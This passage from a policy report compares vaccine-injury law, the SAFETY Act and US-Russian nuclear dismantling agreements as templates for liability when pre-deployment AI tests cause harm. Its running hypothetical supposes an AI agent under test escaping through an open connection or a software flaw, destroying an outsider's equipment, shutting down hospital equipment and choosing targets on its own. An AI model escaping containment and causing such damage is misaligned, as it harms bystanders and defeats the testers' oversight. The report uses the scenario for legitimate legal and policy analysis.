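| Accident, SAFETY Act testing designation | $10 million | nothing | $1.99 billion | nothing |
| Terrorist attack, SAFETY Act testing designation | $10 million | nothing | nothing | $1.99 billion |
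| Terrorist attack, SAFETY Act certification | nothing | nothing | nothing | $2 billion |

If the evaluator alone had the Public Law 85-804 clause, the government could probably seek the developer's share of the loss after paying the outsider. A developer with 60 percent of the fault would owe $1.2 billion. The developer would therefore want the clause before it handed over the model, either in its own contract with the government or in a subcontract with the evaluator.

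## Emergency vaccines: the government takes the manufacturers' place

The SAFETY Act caps what a company owes after a terrorist attack and leaves victims to bear any losses above the cap. Congress has handled emergency vaccines in two other ways. In 1976, it required people injured by a swine flu vaccine to sue the United States instead of the manufacturers. Since 2005, it has let the health secretary give everyone involved in an emergency vaccine, including the government, immunity from almost all lawsuits. Injured people can apply to a compensation fund instead.

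### How liability held up a vaccine

In early 1976, Army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey, caught a flu virus similar to the one that killed about half a million Americans in 1918. Congress provided $135 million to vaccinate the whole population by the end of November. *The Swine Flu Program* (Staats, 1977), a report by the head of GAO, describes how liability nearly ended the program before anyone was vaccinated.

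Insurers excluded the vaccine from the manufacturers' ordinary policies. They worried more about groundless claims than about defective vaccine, since some of the many people vaccinated would fall ill for other reasons and sue. One insurance official estimated that defending against claims would cost $9.5 billion to $25 billion even if every claim failed. Past experience gave little support for this estimate. Between 1970 and 1975, manufacturers had distributed more than 70 million doses of flu vaccine, faced fewer than 20 claims, and settled none for more than $26,000.

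The manufacturers asked the government to cover only claims that did not arise from their own negligence. They feared decisions like *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories* (1974), in which a federal appeals court held the maker of a polio vaccine liable, even though there had been no carelessness in production, because nobody at a public clinic had properly warned of the risk. The swine flu program would rely heavily on such clinics.

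The health department offered to take over warning patients, but the Anti-Deficiency Act prevented it from promising to pay if its warnings proved inadequate. It could not use Public Law 85-804 either, because no president gave it that power until 2001. The manufacturers threatened to stop production and withhold the vaccine they had already made. The first delivery slipped from July to October, mainly because of the dispute over liability. Three of the four manufacturers said they kept producing at full capacity during the delay, so the dispute seems to have delayed the vaccine's release more than its production.

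This is much stronger evidence that liability can stop participation than the 2026 pauses in AI testing, which Anthropic and AISI attributed to security failures.

### The government as defendant

President Ford signed U.S. Congress' *Public Law 94-380* (1976) on August 12. It set out the following procedure:

1. An injured person filed a claim with the government under the procedures of the FTCA. If the government refused it, she could sue the United States.
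2. If she sued a manufacturer instead, the attorney general certified that the claim concerned the swine flu program. A federal court then took the case, and the United States replaced the manufacturer as defendant.
3. The court applied the state law that would have governed a suit against the manufacturer, including strict liability and breach of warranty.
4. If she won, the United States paid.
5. The government could then sue the manufacturer for whatever part of the damages and legal costs resulted from its negligence or breach of contract.

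The third step allowed strict liability, which the FTCA ordinarily does not. Congress also lifted the discretionary function exception for claims based on what a manufacturer or other participant had done.

The act also protected distributors, and clinics and health workers who gave the vaccine free and used the government's consent procedures. In return, the manufacturers could not make a profit on the swine flu vaccine. Participants also had to help the government defend claims. If a participant refused, a court could make it the defendant again. A similar rule for AI tests could require an evaluator to hand over its logs.

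The government's right to recover money from the manufacturers gave them a reason to stay careful, but their insurance weakened that incentive. They arranged $230 million of cover against the government's claims, setting aside the first $10 million themselves and paying more than 60 insurers $8.65 million to cover the rest. The government funded both sums as part of the vaccine's cost, so the first $18.65 million it recovered from the manufacturers would only return what it had paid for their cover.

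The Congressional Budget Office expected the government to recover only $2.58 million from all participants. Staats noted that officials tested and approved every batch, which would make it harder to blame a manufacturer later. An AI institute that had inspected and approved an evaluator's network could likewise find it harder to blame the evaluator.

### What the swine flu program paid

Vaccinations began on October 1, 1976. Officials stopped them in mid-December after finding a strong statistical association with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease that can cause paralysis (Stapleton 1984, *Gaul v. United States*). The expected epidemic never came. Before the halt, clinics and doctors had given about 45 million vaccinations, enough for 22 percent of the population, according to GAO.

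GAO found that by December 1978, people had filed claims for about $3.2 billion, and the government had paid 11 claims, totaling about $36,600. By October 1980, there were 3,965 claims and 1,384 lawsuits, and payments had reached about $13.2 million. Final payments were almost certainly higher, because 1,157 of the lawsuits were still pending.

The insurers were right that past experience was a poor guide. The program produced about 200 times as many claims as the 70 million earlier doses had. But even the $3.2 billion that claimants sought was far below the estimate for defense costs alone.

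Suing the government was slow; GAO found that settled claims took an average of 611 days. However, people with Guillain-Barré syndrome had less to prove than most plaintiffs, because they did not have to show that a manufacturer or an official had been careless. According to the opinion in *Padgett v. United States*, reproduced by Casemine, if the government accepted that someone had developed the syndrome after vaccination, that person had to prove only that the vaccine had caused it.

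### Immunity under the PREP Act

Staats urged Congress to settle its liability policy before the country needed another mass vaccination. Congress eventually chose immunity from liability in emergencies, through the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005.

Under the U.S. Code's *§ 247d–6d*, the health secretary can issue a declaration when a disease or other health threat is an emergency or there is a credible risk that it will become one. The declaration lists the protected products, known as covered countermeasures, which can include vaccines, drugs and medical devices. It also specifies the diseases, dates, people and places the protection covers. No court can review the secretary's decision.

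The immunity protects manufacturers, distributors, program planners, the people who prescribe or give the product, and the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic Flu and Medical Biodefense Countermeasure Liability Limitation*. It covers death, injury, property damage and lost business connected with someone's use of the product, even if the cause was a mistake in the product's design or clinical testing.

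The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by willful misconduct. The victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the defendant:

- acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose;
- knew that it had no legal or factual justification;
- disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

Recklessness does not count as willful misconduct. If federal health law regulates what a manufacturer did, that conduct also cannot count unless the government has taken enforcement action and obtained a penalty or another remedy. A victim's right to sue a manufacturer may therefore depend on whether officials act first. The FRONTIER Act would give AI auditors immunity with a similar exception, but without a compensation fund.

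### The compensation fund

People who cannot sue can apply to the Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program, run by the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), an agency of the health department. The Congressional Research Service's *Compensation for COVID-19 Vaccine Injuries* (2025) explains that applicants do not have to prove fault but generally must apply within a year of receiving the product. The program pays only for deaths and serious injuries. Unless the injury is on an official list, the applicant needs compelling medical and scientific evidence that the product directly caused it. Applicants cannot appeal to a court.

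The program pays reasonable medical expenses, lost income and a death benefit. It caps lost-income payments at $50,000 a year and pays nothing for legal fees or pain and suffering, according to The Defender's *COVID Vaccine Injury Program Paid for One Death in March* (2026). The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, a group that campaigns against many vaccines. A recent death benefit was $370,376, according to *Another C19 vax death compensated by CICP* (2026) in The Vaccine Court, a newsletter critical of the program.

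These are the totals in HRSA's *Countermeasures Injury Compensation Program (CICP) Data* (2026), as of June 1, 2026:

| Claims | All products since 2010 | COVID-19 products |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 14,760 | 14,152 |
| Decided | 8,004 | 7,407 |
| Denied | 7,855 | 7,298 |
| Found eligible | 149 | 109 |
| Paid | 90 | 60 |

The 60 COVID-19 payments total about $7.45 million, according to The Defender's *Federal COVID Vaccine Injury Program Pays for Another Death*. HRSA had yet to decide how much to pay another 45 eligible applicants, and four had no expenses that the program covers.

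The program was not ready for so many claims. GAO's *COVID-19* reports that the program had decided only 3,483 of 13,824 claims by June 2024. Officials told GAO that they had lacked staff and money and had outdated information systems. By June 2026, the number of undecided claims had fallen from more than 10,000 to 6,756.

COVID-19 vaccines are due to keep their immunity from liability until the end of 2029. *Kennedy Ends Covid EUA Declarations, but PREP Act Shield Remains* (Kyrylenko, 2026) reported on July 1 that the health department was ending the separate declarations that had allowed emergency use of COVID-19 products but leaving the immunity in place.

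### Is the exchange fair?

Critics say the public gave up its right to sue and received very little in return. In December 2025, two women sued HRSA after it denied their claims, arguing that its eligibility rules violate their constitutional rights. Their lawyer, Ray Flores, told The Defender that many injured people do not know the program exists and that its payments are "insultingly low". In another case, according to The Defender, the health department told the court that the program is an adequate alternative remedy.

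HRSA has denied more than 98 percent of the COVID-19 claims it has decided. That alone does not prove the program unfair, because more than 260 million Americans received a COVID-19 vaccine and many would have fallen seriously ill soon afterwards by coincidence. It is more troubling that about three-quarters of the denials were because the applicant had not submitted requested medical records (2,944 claims) or had missed the deadline (2,633), since deserving applicants could have been among them. HRSA rejected only 1,457 claims because the evidence was too weak or the injury did not qualify.

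The ordinary program for routine vaccines such as measles is more generous in most respects. Applicants generally have three years from the first symptom of an injury to file, can recover legal fees, and can appeal to a court. If they are dissatisfied with the result, they may also be able to sue the manufacturer, within limits. However, the program's death benefit is lower, at $250,000.

In 1976, manufacturers withheld a vaccine that the government wanted until the government replaced them as defendant. This supports the argument that, without immunity, companies would hesitate to make or sell vaccines when people most need them. But those manufacturers were willing to remain liable for their own negligence. The PREP Act protects companies from negligence claims too, which is more than the manufacturers asked for in 1976.

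European governments obtained COVID-19 vaccines without removing patients' right to sue. Instead, their purchase contracts promised to indemnify manufacturers for certain claims. This suggests that a government with enough money can persuade companies to take part without granting them immunity, though it may have to pay more for accidents.

Speed is a better argument for the PREP Act, but a law that left victims someone to sue could be just as quick. In 1976, companies waited months for Congress to pass a law, whereas the health secretary can now issue a declaration as soon as an emergency begins. Congress could keep that speed by passing a standing law that made the government the defendant whenever the secretary issued a declaration.

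The case for immunity is also weaker for AI tests than for vaccines. A person who accepts a vaccine receives some protection from disease and can learn about the risks first, but an outsider harmed by an AI test has neither advantage.

### The accident under both laws

If Congress copied the 1976 act word for word for AI tests, the outsider would still have to sue the developer and the evaluator over its wrecked equipment, because the act covered only personal injury and death. Copying the PREP Act would be much worse for the outsider. That act's immunity includes property damage, but its fund pays only for injury and death, so the outsider would receive nothing. This would be true even if the evaluator had left the connection open on purpose, because the act's exception for willful misconduct does not cover property damage.

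Suppose Congress extended the 1976 rules to property damage. The outsider sues the United States, which pays the full $100 million. A court again finds the developer 60 percent at fault and the evaluator 40 percent. The government recovers $60 million from the developer but only $15 million of the evaluator's $40 million share, so the public bears the remaining $25 million. The table ignores legal costs and assumes a state where each wrongdoer owes only its own share.

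| Rules for the $100 million loss | Developer pays | Evaluator pays | Public pays | Outsider's unpaid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 act as written | $60 million | $15 million | nothing | $25 million |
| 1976 act extended to property | $60 million | $15 million | $25 million | nothing |
| PREP Act as written | nothing | nothing | nothing | $100 million |

Under the extended 1976 rules, the developer would pay $1.2 billion of the $2 billion loss, the evaluator $15 million and the public $785 million. Under the PREP Act, the outsider would bear the whole loss.

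The extended 1976 rules would still bankrupt the evaluator. Congress could prevent this by limiting what the government may recover from a small organization, or by paying for its insurance, as the government did for the vaccine manufacturers. Like a safe harbor, either measure might make the evaluator less careful.

Suppose instead that nobody was careless, the agent escaped through an unknown software flaw, and the state's courts applied strict liability to such tests. The government would pay the outsider $100 million and recover nothing from the developer or the evaluator. The vaccine manufacturers wanted this protection in 1976, and it may appeal to a developer that trusts its own precautions but fears strict liability.

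The two laws would also treat an injured person differently. Suppose the agent shut down a hospital's equipment and a patient died. Under the 1976 rules, the family could sue the government for whatever damages state law allowed, except punitive damages. Under the PREP Act, the family would probably have to rely on the fund, which would pay a death benefit and perhaps some medical expenses, and they would generally have to apply within a year. Thousands of people who received a vaccine applied too late, even though they knew the date they received it. A family might not learn for more than a year that an AI test had caused the death, and by then they could have lost their only remedy.

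## Dismantling Soviet weapons: a liability dispute between governments

Congress could decide who paid for swine flu vaccine injuries because American law applied to both the manufacturers and the patients. When two governments do hazardous work together, neither can legislate for the other. The space station partners gave up claims against one another, but Russia agreed in 1992 to accept almost all the liability when the United States helped it dismantle Soviet weapons. Russia came to regret this and was still negotiating the terms in 2013.

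### The program and its liability article

When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, it left nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Congress responded by creating what became the Cooperative Threat Reduction program. The US Defense Department paid for equipment, training and contractors to help move warheads to safe storage, scrap missiles and submarines, and destroy chemical weapons. By 2006 the program had helped deactivate or destroy 6,828 warheads, 152 bombers and 29 nuclear submarines, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Extend Threat Reduction Authority*.

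The two countries signed an "umbrella" agreement, whose terms applied to many separate projects, on June 17, 1992. Article VII of the *United States and Russian Agreement on the SSD Program* (1992) contains the liability terms:

- Except for contractual claims, Russia cannot sue the United States, its contractors or the employees of either over damage to Russian state property or injuries to Russian personnel.
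- Russia is responsible for third parties' claims over what American employees and contractors do "in the performance of official duty".
- Either country may still pay compensation under its own laws, and people may still sue Russian nationals and permanent residents.

The United States accepted no similar duties. Russia's duties continue indefinitely after the agreement ends, unless both countries agree otherwise in writing. Under a separate 1992 agreement on chemical weapons, the United States was also not responsible if the equipment or training it supplied failed.

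Suppose an American contractor supplied a crane with a weak cable, and the crane dropped a missile that wrecked a Russian military building and injured people in a nearby village. Russia would have to pay to repair the building, unless the contractor had breached a contract. Russia would also be responsible for any claims the villagers brought against the contractor. This would be true even if the contractor had been grossly negligent.

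Article VII does not require Russia to buy insurance or set money aside, and it does not contain the word "indemnify". Brubaker and Spector (2003), in *Liability and Western Nonproliferation Assistance to Russia*, explain that the US government understood "responsibility" to mean that Russia had to repay any successful claim. They add that some observers thought later agreements that used "indemnify" were stronger.

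### Why Washington and its contractors insisted

Without protection from liability, donors that helped Russia could have increased their own legal risk. Brubaker and Spector imagine an accident at a Russian nuclear power plant that causes $50 million of uncompensated damage in the United States. If the United States had helped make the plant safer, victims everywhere might sue the US government for all the damage from the accident, which could cost billions. Donors could also argue that Russia would have been liable for its own reactors and weapons if they had not helped, and that their help made accidents less likely.

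Another reason was that the administration expected weaker terms to lead Congress to restrict the program further, according to *Cooperative Threat Reduction Negotiations* by Susan Koch, a former US official.

Contractors faced claims far larger than their profits, and many did not trust Russia's promise. According to Brubaker and Spector, the Defense Department and its contractors tried to leave the most dangerous jobs, such as dismantling nuclear submarines, to Russian companies. For other programs, several of the Energy Department's national laboratories demanded and got indemnities from the US government. The government did not offer these to purely private firms, many of which declined to take part.

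European companies also feared claims, and some that had finished work for a European Union program refused to hand over their reports in case someone who relied on them sued. The European Commission promised to press Russia to honor its commitments, but the companies insisted on a letter from Russia's atomic energy ministry confirming the protection for each contract. In a similar program to build reactors in North Korea, General Electric asked the US government for an indemnity, did not get one and withdrew.

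This is better evidence that liability deters participants than anything yet public about AI evaluators. Spector was well placed to know because he had been a senior official in the Energy Department's nonproliferation office, though he and Brubaker do not say how many firms declined. AI evaluators could likewise leave the most dangerous tests to those with government protection from liability.

### Why Moscow came to object

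Russia accepted Article VII when it badly needed money and had few laws or earlier agreements that conflicted with it. The agreement was also ready for the first summit between the American and Russian presidents. Koch writes that by 1999 Russia had laws that contradicted the liability terms, and that its officials probably thought an inexperienced government had given too much away. She acknowledges that her account of Russian thinking is speculative.

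Russia also had practical objections. It could not easily check complicated foreign equipment for defects, and in 1995 the United States had supplied flawed computer code for keeping track of nuclear materials. The two sides also disagreed about how dangerous conditions were before help arrived. Russia had long insisted that its reactors were safe, so it could see foreign work on them as an added risk.

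The hardest objection to settle concerned deliberate harm. Russian officials complained that an American could sabotage a facility and Russia would still have to pay. A US official told the Arms Control Association in 2006 that this was only a Russian "interpretation". The text gives each side some support. Russia is responsible for third-party claims only over acts done as part of official duty, which would hardly include sabotage, but the ban on Russia's own claims is not limited to official acts.

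### What the dispute delayed

The umbrella agreement was due to expire in June 1999. The United States expected a simple extension, but Russia asked for major changes, including weaker liability protection. In mid-May, the Defense Department gave its contractors 30 days' notice that work in Russia would stop. Russia then proposed applying the extension provisionally while its parliament considered it. The liability terms stayed in place without an immediate decision on their conflict with Russian law, and the work continued without a break.

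Two Energy Department agreements from 1998 had weaker liability terms, and both lapsed in 2003 after the United States refused to renew them without stronger ones. The first, which covered scientific work on disposing of plutonium, lapsed on July 24. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Plutonium disposition agreement lapses*, it had not adopted the umbrella terms because it involved no construction. The second, the Nuclear Cities Initiative, helped close weapons production sites and find civilian work for their scientists. It lapsed that September.

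The US energy secretary said that existing Nuclear Cities projects would continue despite the lapses, and a spokesman said that some plutonium work might proceed under another agreement, according to Kucia, in *Liability Concerns Jeopardize Renewal of Nonproliferation Programs*. But the Energy Department would not start new projects in either program until the two countries settled the dispute. Six members of Congress had asked the president to extend both agreements during the negotiations. An extension would have avoided this delay but might have reduced the pressure on Russia.

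The largest delay was to a plan for each country to dispose of 34 metric tons of weapons plutonium, by turning it into reactor fuel or by other means. The two governments had agreed on the plan in 2000 but postponed settling the liability terms for building Russia's fuel plant. In 2003 they still hoped to start construction in 2004 and disposal in 2007. By 2005 the Energy Department had not been able to start, and it had moved the plant's tentative completion date to 2010, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Near Liability Accord*. The dispute also held up the matching American plant, although liability in Russia had nothing to do with building it.

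The negotiators reached a preliminary agreement in July 2005, and Russia took more than a year to approve it. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Sign Plutonium Accord* describes the protocol the two countries signed on September 15, 2006. Under the protocol, the two governments would consult if Russia believed an American had deliberately caused damage. If they had not settled the matter within 90 days, Russia could bring a claim against that person, but not against the person's employer or the US government.

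### Delays with other causes

The plutonium program remained stalled after the governments settled the liability dispute. Digges (2006) reported that a lack of congressional funding and changes in Russia's plans could still stop it. The US House of Representatives had cut $320 million from the American plant, and the congressman who led the push for the cut argued that Russia no longer wanted to use the same method. The plutonium agreement and the liability protocol did not enter into force until July 13, 2011, according to the US State Department's *Agreement Concerning the Management and Disposition of Plutonium* (2000). Russia suspended the agreement in 2016 as relations worsened, and the United States abandoned its unfinished plant in 2018 because of the cost.

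Liability therefore accounts for at most about three of the eight years between mid-2003 and mid-2011. Even then, it was not the only obstacle to joint nuclear work. The National Academies' *Legal Obstacles and Opportunities*, a report by a joint committee of the American and Russian academies of science, says that the liability impasse had done significant harm, but also lists disputes over taxes, visas and access to secret sites. In 2002, American work in Russia was at risk for a purely political reason, because the US president could not certify that Russia was complying with agreements on chemical and biological weapons.

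Despite the dispute, Russia extended the umbrella agreement in June 2006 for another seven years on the same terms, three months before getting its exception for deliberate harm in the plutonium program. Russia may have treated the two differently because the umbrella agreement covered many projects that Russian ministries and shipyards wanted to keep, so they would have lost much more if it had expired. Koch gives a similar explanation for the 1999 extension.

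The umbrella agreement ended on June 17, 2013. The White House's *United States and Russian Federation Sign New Bilateral Framework* (2013) announced that joint nuclear security work would continue under a multilateral agreement and a new bilateral protocol. According to Inside Defense, the protocol protected Americans unless Russia believed they had intended to cause harm, in which case the governments would consult first. The new arrangement seemed narrower, and the environmental group Bellona (2013) found it largely unclear what American programs could still do in Russia. Liability was probably only part of the reason for the change, since Russia could now pay for much of the work itself and had less need to accept terms it disliked.

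### The European alternative

The multilateral agreement that replaced the umbrella was the framework agreement for the Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Programme in the Russian Federation (MNEPR). Russia, nine European countries, two European bodies and the United States signed it in Stockholm on May 21, 2003. It covered the cleanup of spent nuclear fuel and radioactive waste, much of it from old submarines. All the signatories except the United States also signed a liability protocol.

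Under the OECD's *Protocol on Claims, Legal Proceedings and Indemnification* (2003), Russia gives up its own claims against the donors and their suppliers, except claims to enforce a contract. It also indemnifies them against third-party claims for nuclear damage and provides their legal defense. Both promises exclude individuals who intended to cause harm, but not their employers. If a Norwegian engineer sabotaged a waste store, Russia could sue the engineer but would still have to protect the engineer's company.

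If a donor asks, Russia must give a contractor a letter confirming the contractor's protection. If a dispute over the letter is not resolved within 90 days, the contractor can take it to arbitration in Stockholm under Swedish law. But Russia keeps its sovereign immunity against claims by third parties and generally does not accept the jurisdiction of foreign courts over those claims.

The protocol is narrower than the umbrella agreement because Russia indemnifies donors only for nuclear damage. If the crane in the earlier example injured the villagers without releasing radiation, the contractor would have to pay them. But the protocol may be easier to enforce, since it contains the word "indemnify", requires prompt payment and gives contractors a neutral place to bring a dispute.

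Digges (2003) reported that the United States had insisted on separating the protocol from the main agreement. The separation let it join the cleanup without accepting weaker liability terms than it already had. Signing the protocol would also have undermined its demand for the umbrella terms in that summer's plutonium talks. The exceptions it accepted in 2006 and 2013 were close to the one the Europeans had accepted in 2003, so it gained little on that point by holding out.

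In December 2024, President Putin signed a law withdrawing Russia from both MNEPR and the protocol, according to www1.ru's *Russia Withdraws from Joint Multilateral Nuclear Environmental Program* (2024). Russia's existing duties under the protocol survive its withdrawal, so a contractor facing an old claim could still start arbitration, but might find it hard to collect.

### Whether Russia could have paid

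No large accident seems to have tested any of these promises. Brubaker and Spector imagine one in which a submarine explodes while an American contractor is helping to dismantle it. Victims sue everyone involved for $500 million, and a court orders the contractor to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. Under the umbrella agreement, Russia would have to reimburse the contractor. But Russia was due to receive about $400 million a year in aid from the same program, so the United States would in effect pay much of the bill. If Russia refused, or claimed sovereign immunity, the contractor would have to pay unless it had an indemnity from the US government.

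Russian insurers had formed a pool to cover nuclear damage, but it was meant to provide at most $80 million. Brubaker and Spector also warn that a US court might refuse to enforce such a one-sided promise, because Russia had little bargaining power when it agreed. They suggest new insurance arrangements, and point out that the donors had asked North Korea, but not Russia, to arrange insurance or other security for its reactors.

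The academies' committee proposed that both countries join an international convention under which all claims for a nuclear accident go to the site's operator and the host country's courts decide them. Its members also contribute to a fund. But the convention covers only civilian nuclear accidents, so it would not have solved the problem for weapons and naval reactors.

### Joint AI tests between rival governments

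Suppose two governments that distrust each other test an AI model together. The visiting side brings the developer's model and an evaluator, and the host government provides the network. The evaluator's staff leave a connection open, and the model destroys $100 million of an outsider's equipment. Under terms like those of the umbrella agreement, the host would be responsible for the full $100 million, or $2 billion in the large version, and could not recover any of it from the visitors. If the host refused to pay, the developer and the evaluator would face the claim. They would also face it if the governments copied the MNEPR protocol word for word, because the damage is not nuclear.

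Making the host pay for damage is harder to justify in an AI test than in dismantling a weapon. Russia already owned the submarines and warheads, and would have been liable for them even without American help. In the AI test, the visitors bring the hazard. A host might reasonably ask the visiting government to indemnify it instead, or ask each side to pay for damage caused by what it controls. The visitors would then be liable for the model and the evaluator's mistakes, and the host for its network.

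The governments would also have to agree on whose courts decide claims. Neither is likely to trust the other's courts, and a foreign state's immunity may block an outsider's suit. Arbitration in a third country would solve this for the participants, as it did in the MNEPR protocol, but the governments would have to open it to outsiders too. Otherwise, those most likely to be harmed would have nowhere to bring a claim.

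Deliberate harm could be the most divisive issue, because a suspicious host may see an escaped agent as attempted espionage. The exceptions in the Russian agreements apply to people who intend harm. If the agent chose its target on its own, the host would have to show that a person intended it to do so, and the developer may hold much of the evidence. Both sides would therefore need access to the test logs during any consultation.

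Such an exception would recover little money, since a saboteur with savings of $200,000 could pay only 0.2 percent of the $100 million. Yet Russia and the United States took years to agree on one, which suggests they cared more about the principle, or about the treatment of their citizens, than about the money. A pre-deployment test may last only a few weeks, so governments would have to settle this before they had a model to test.
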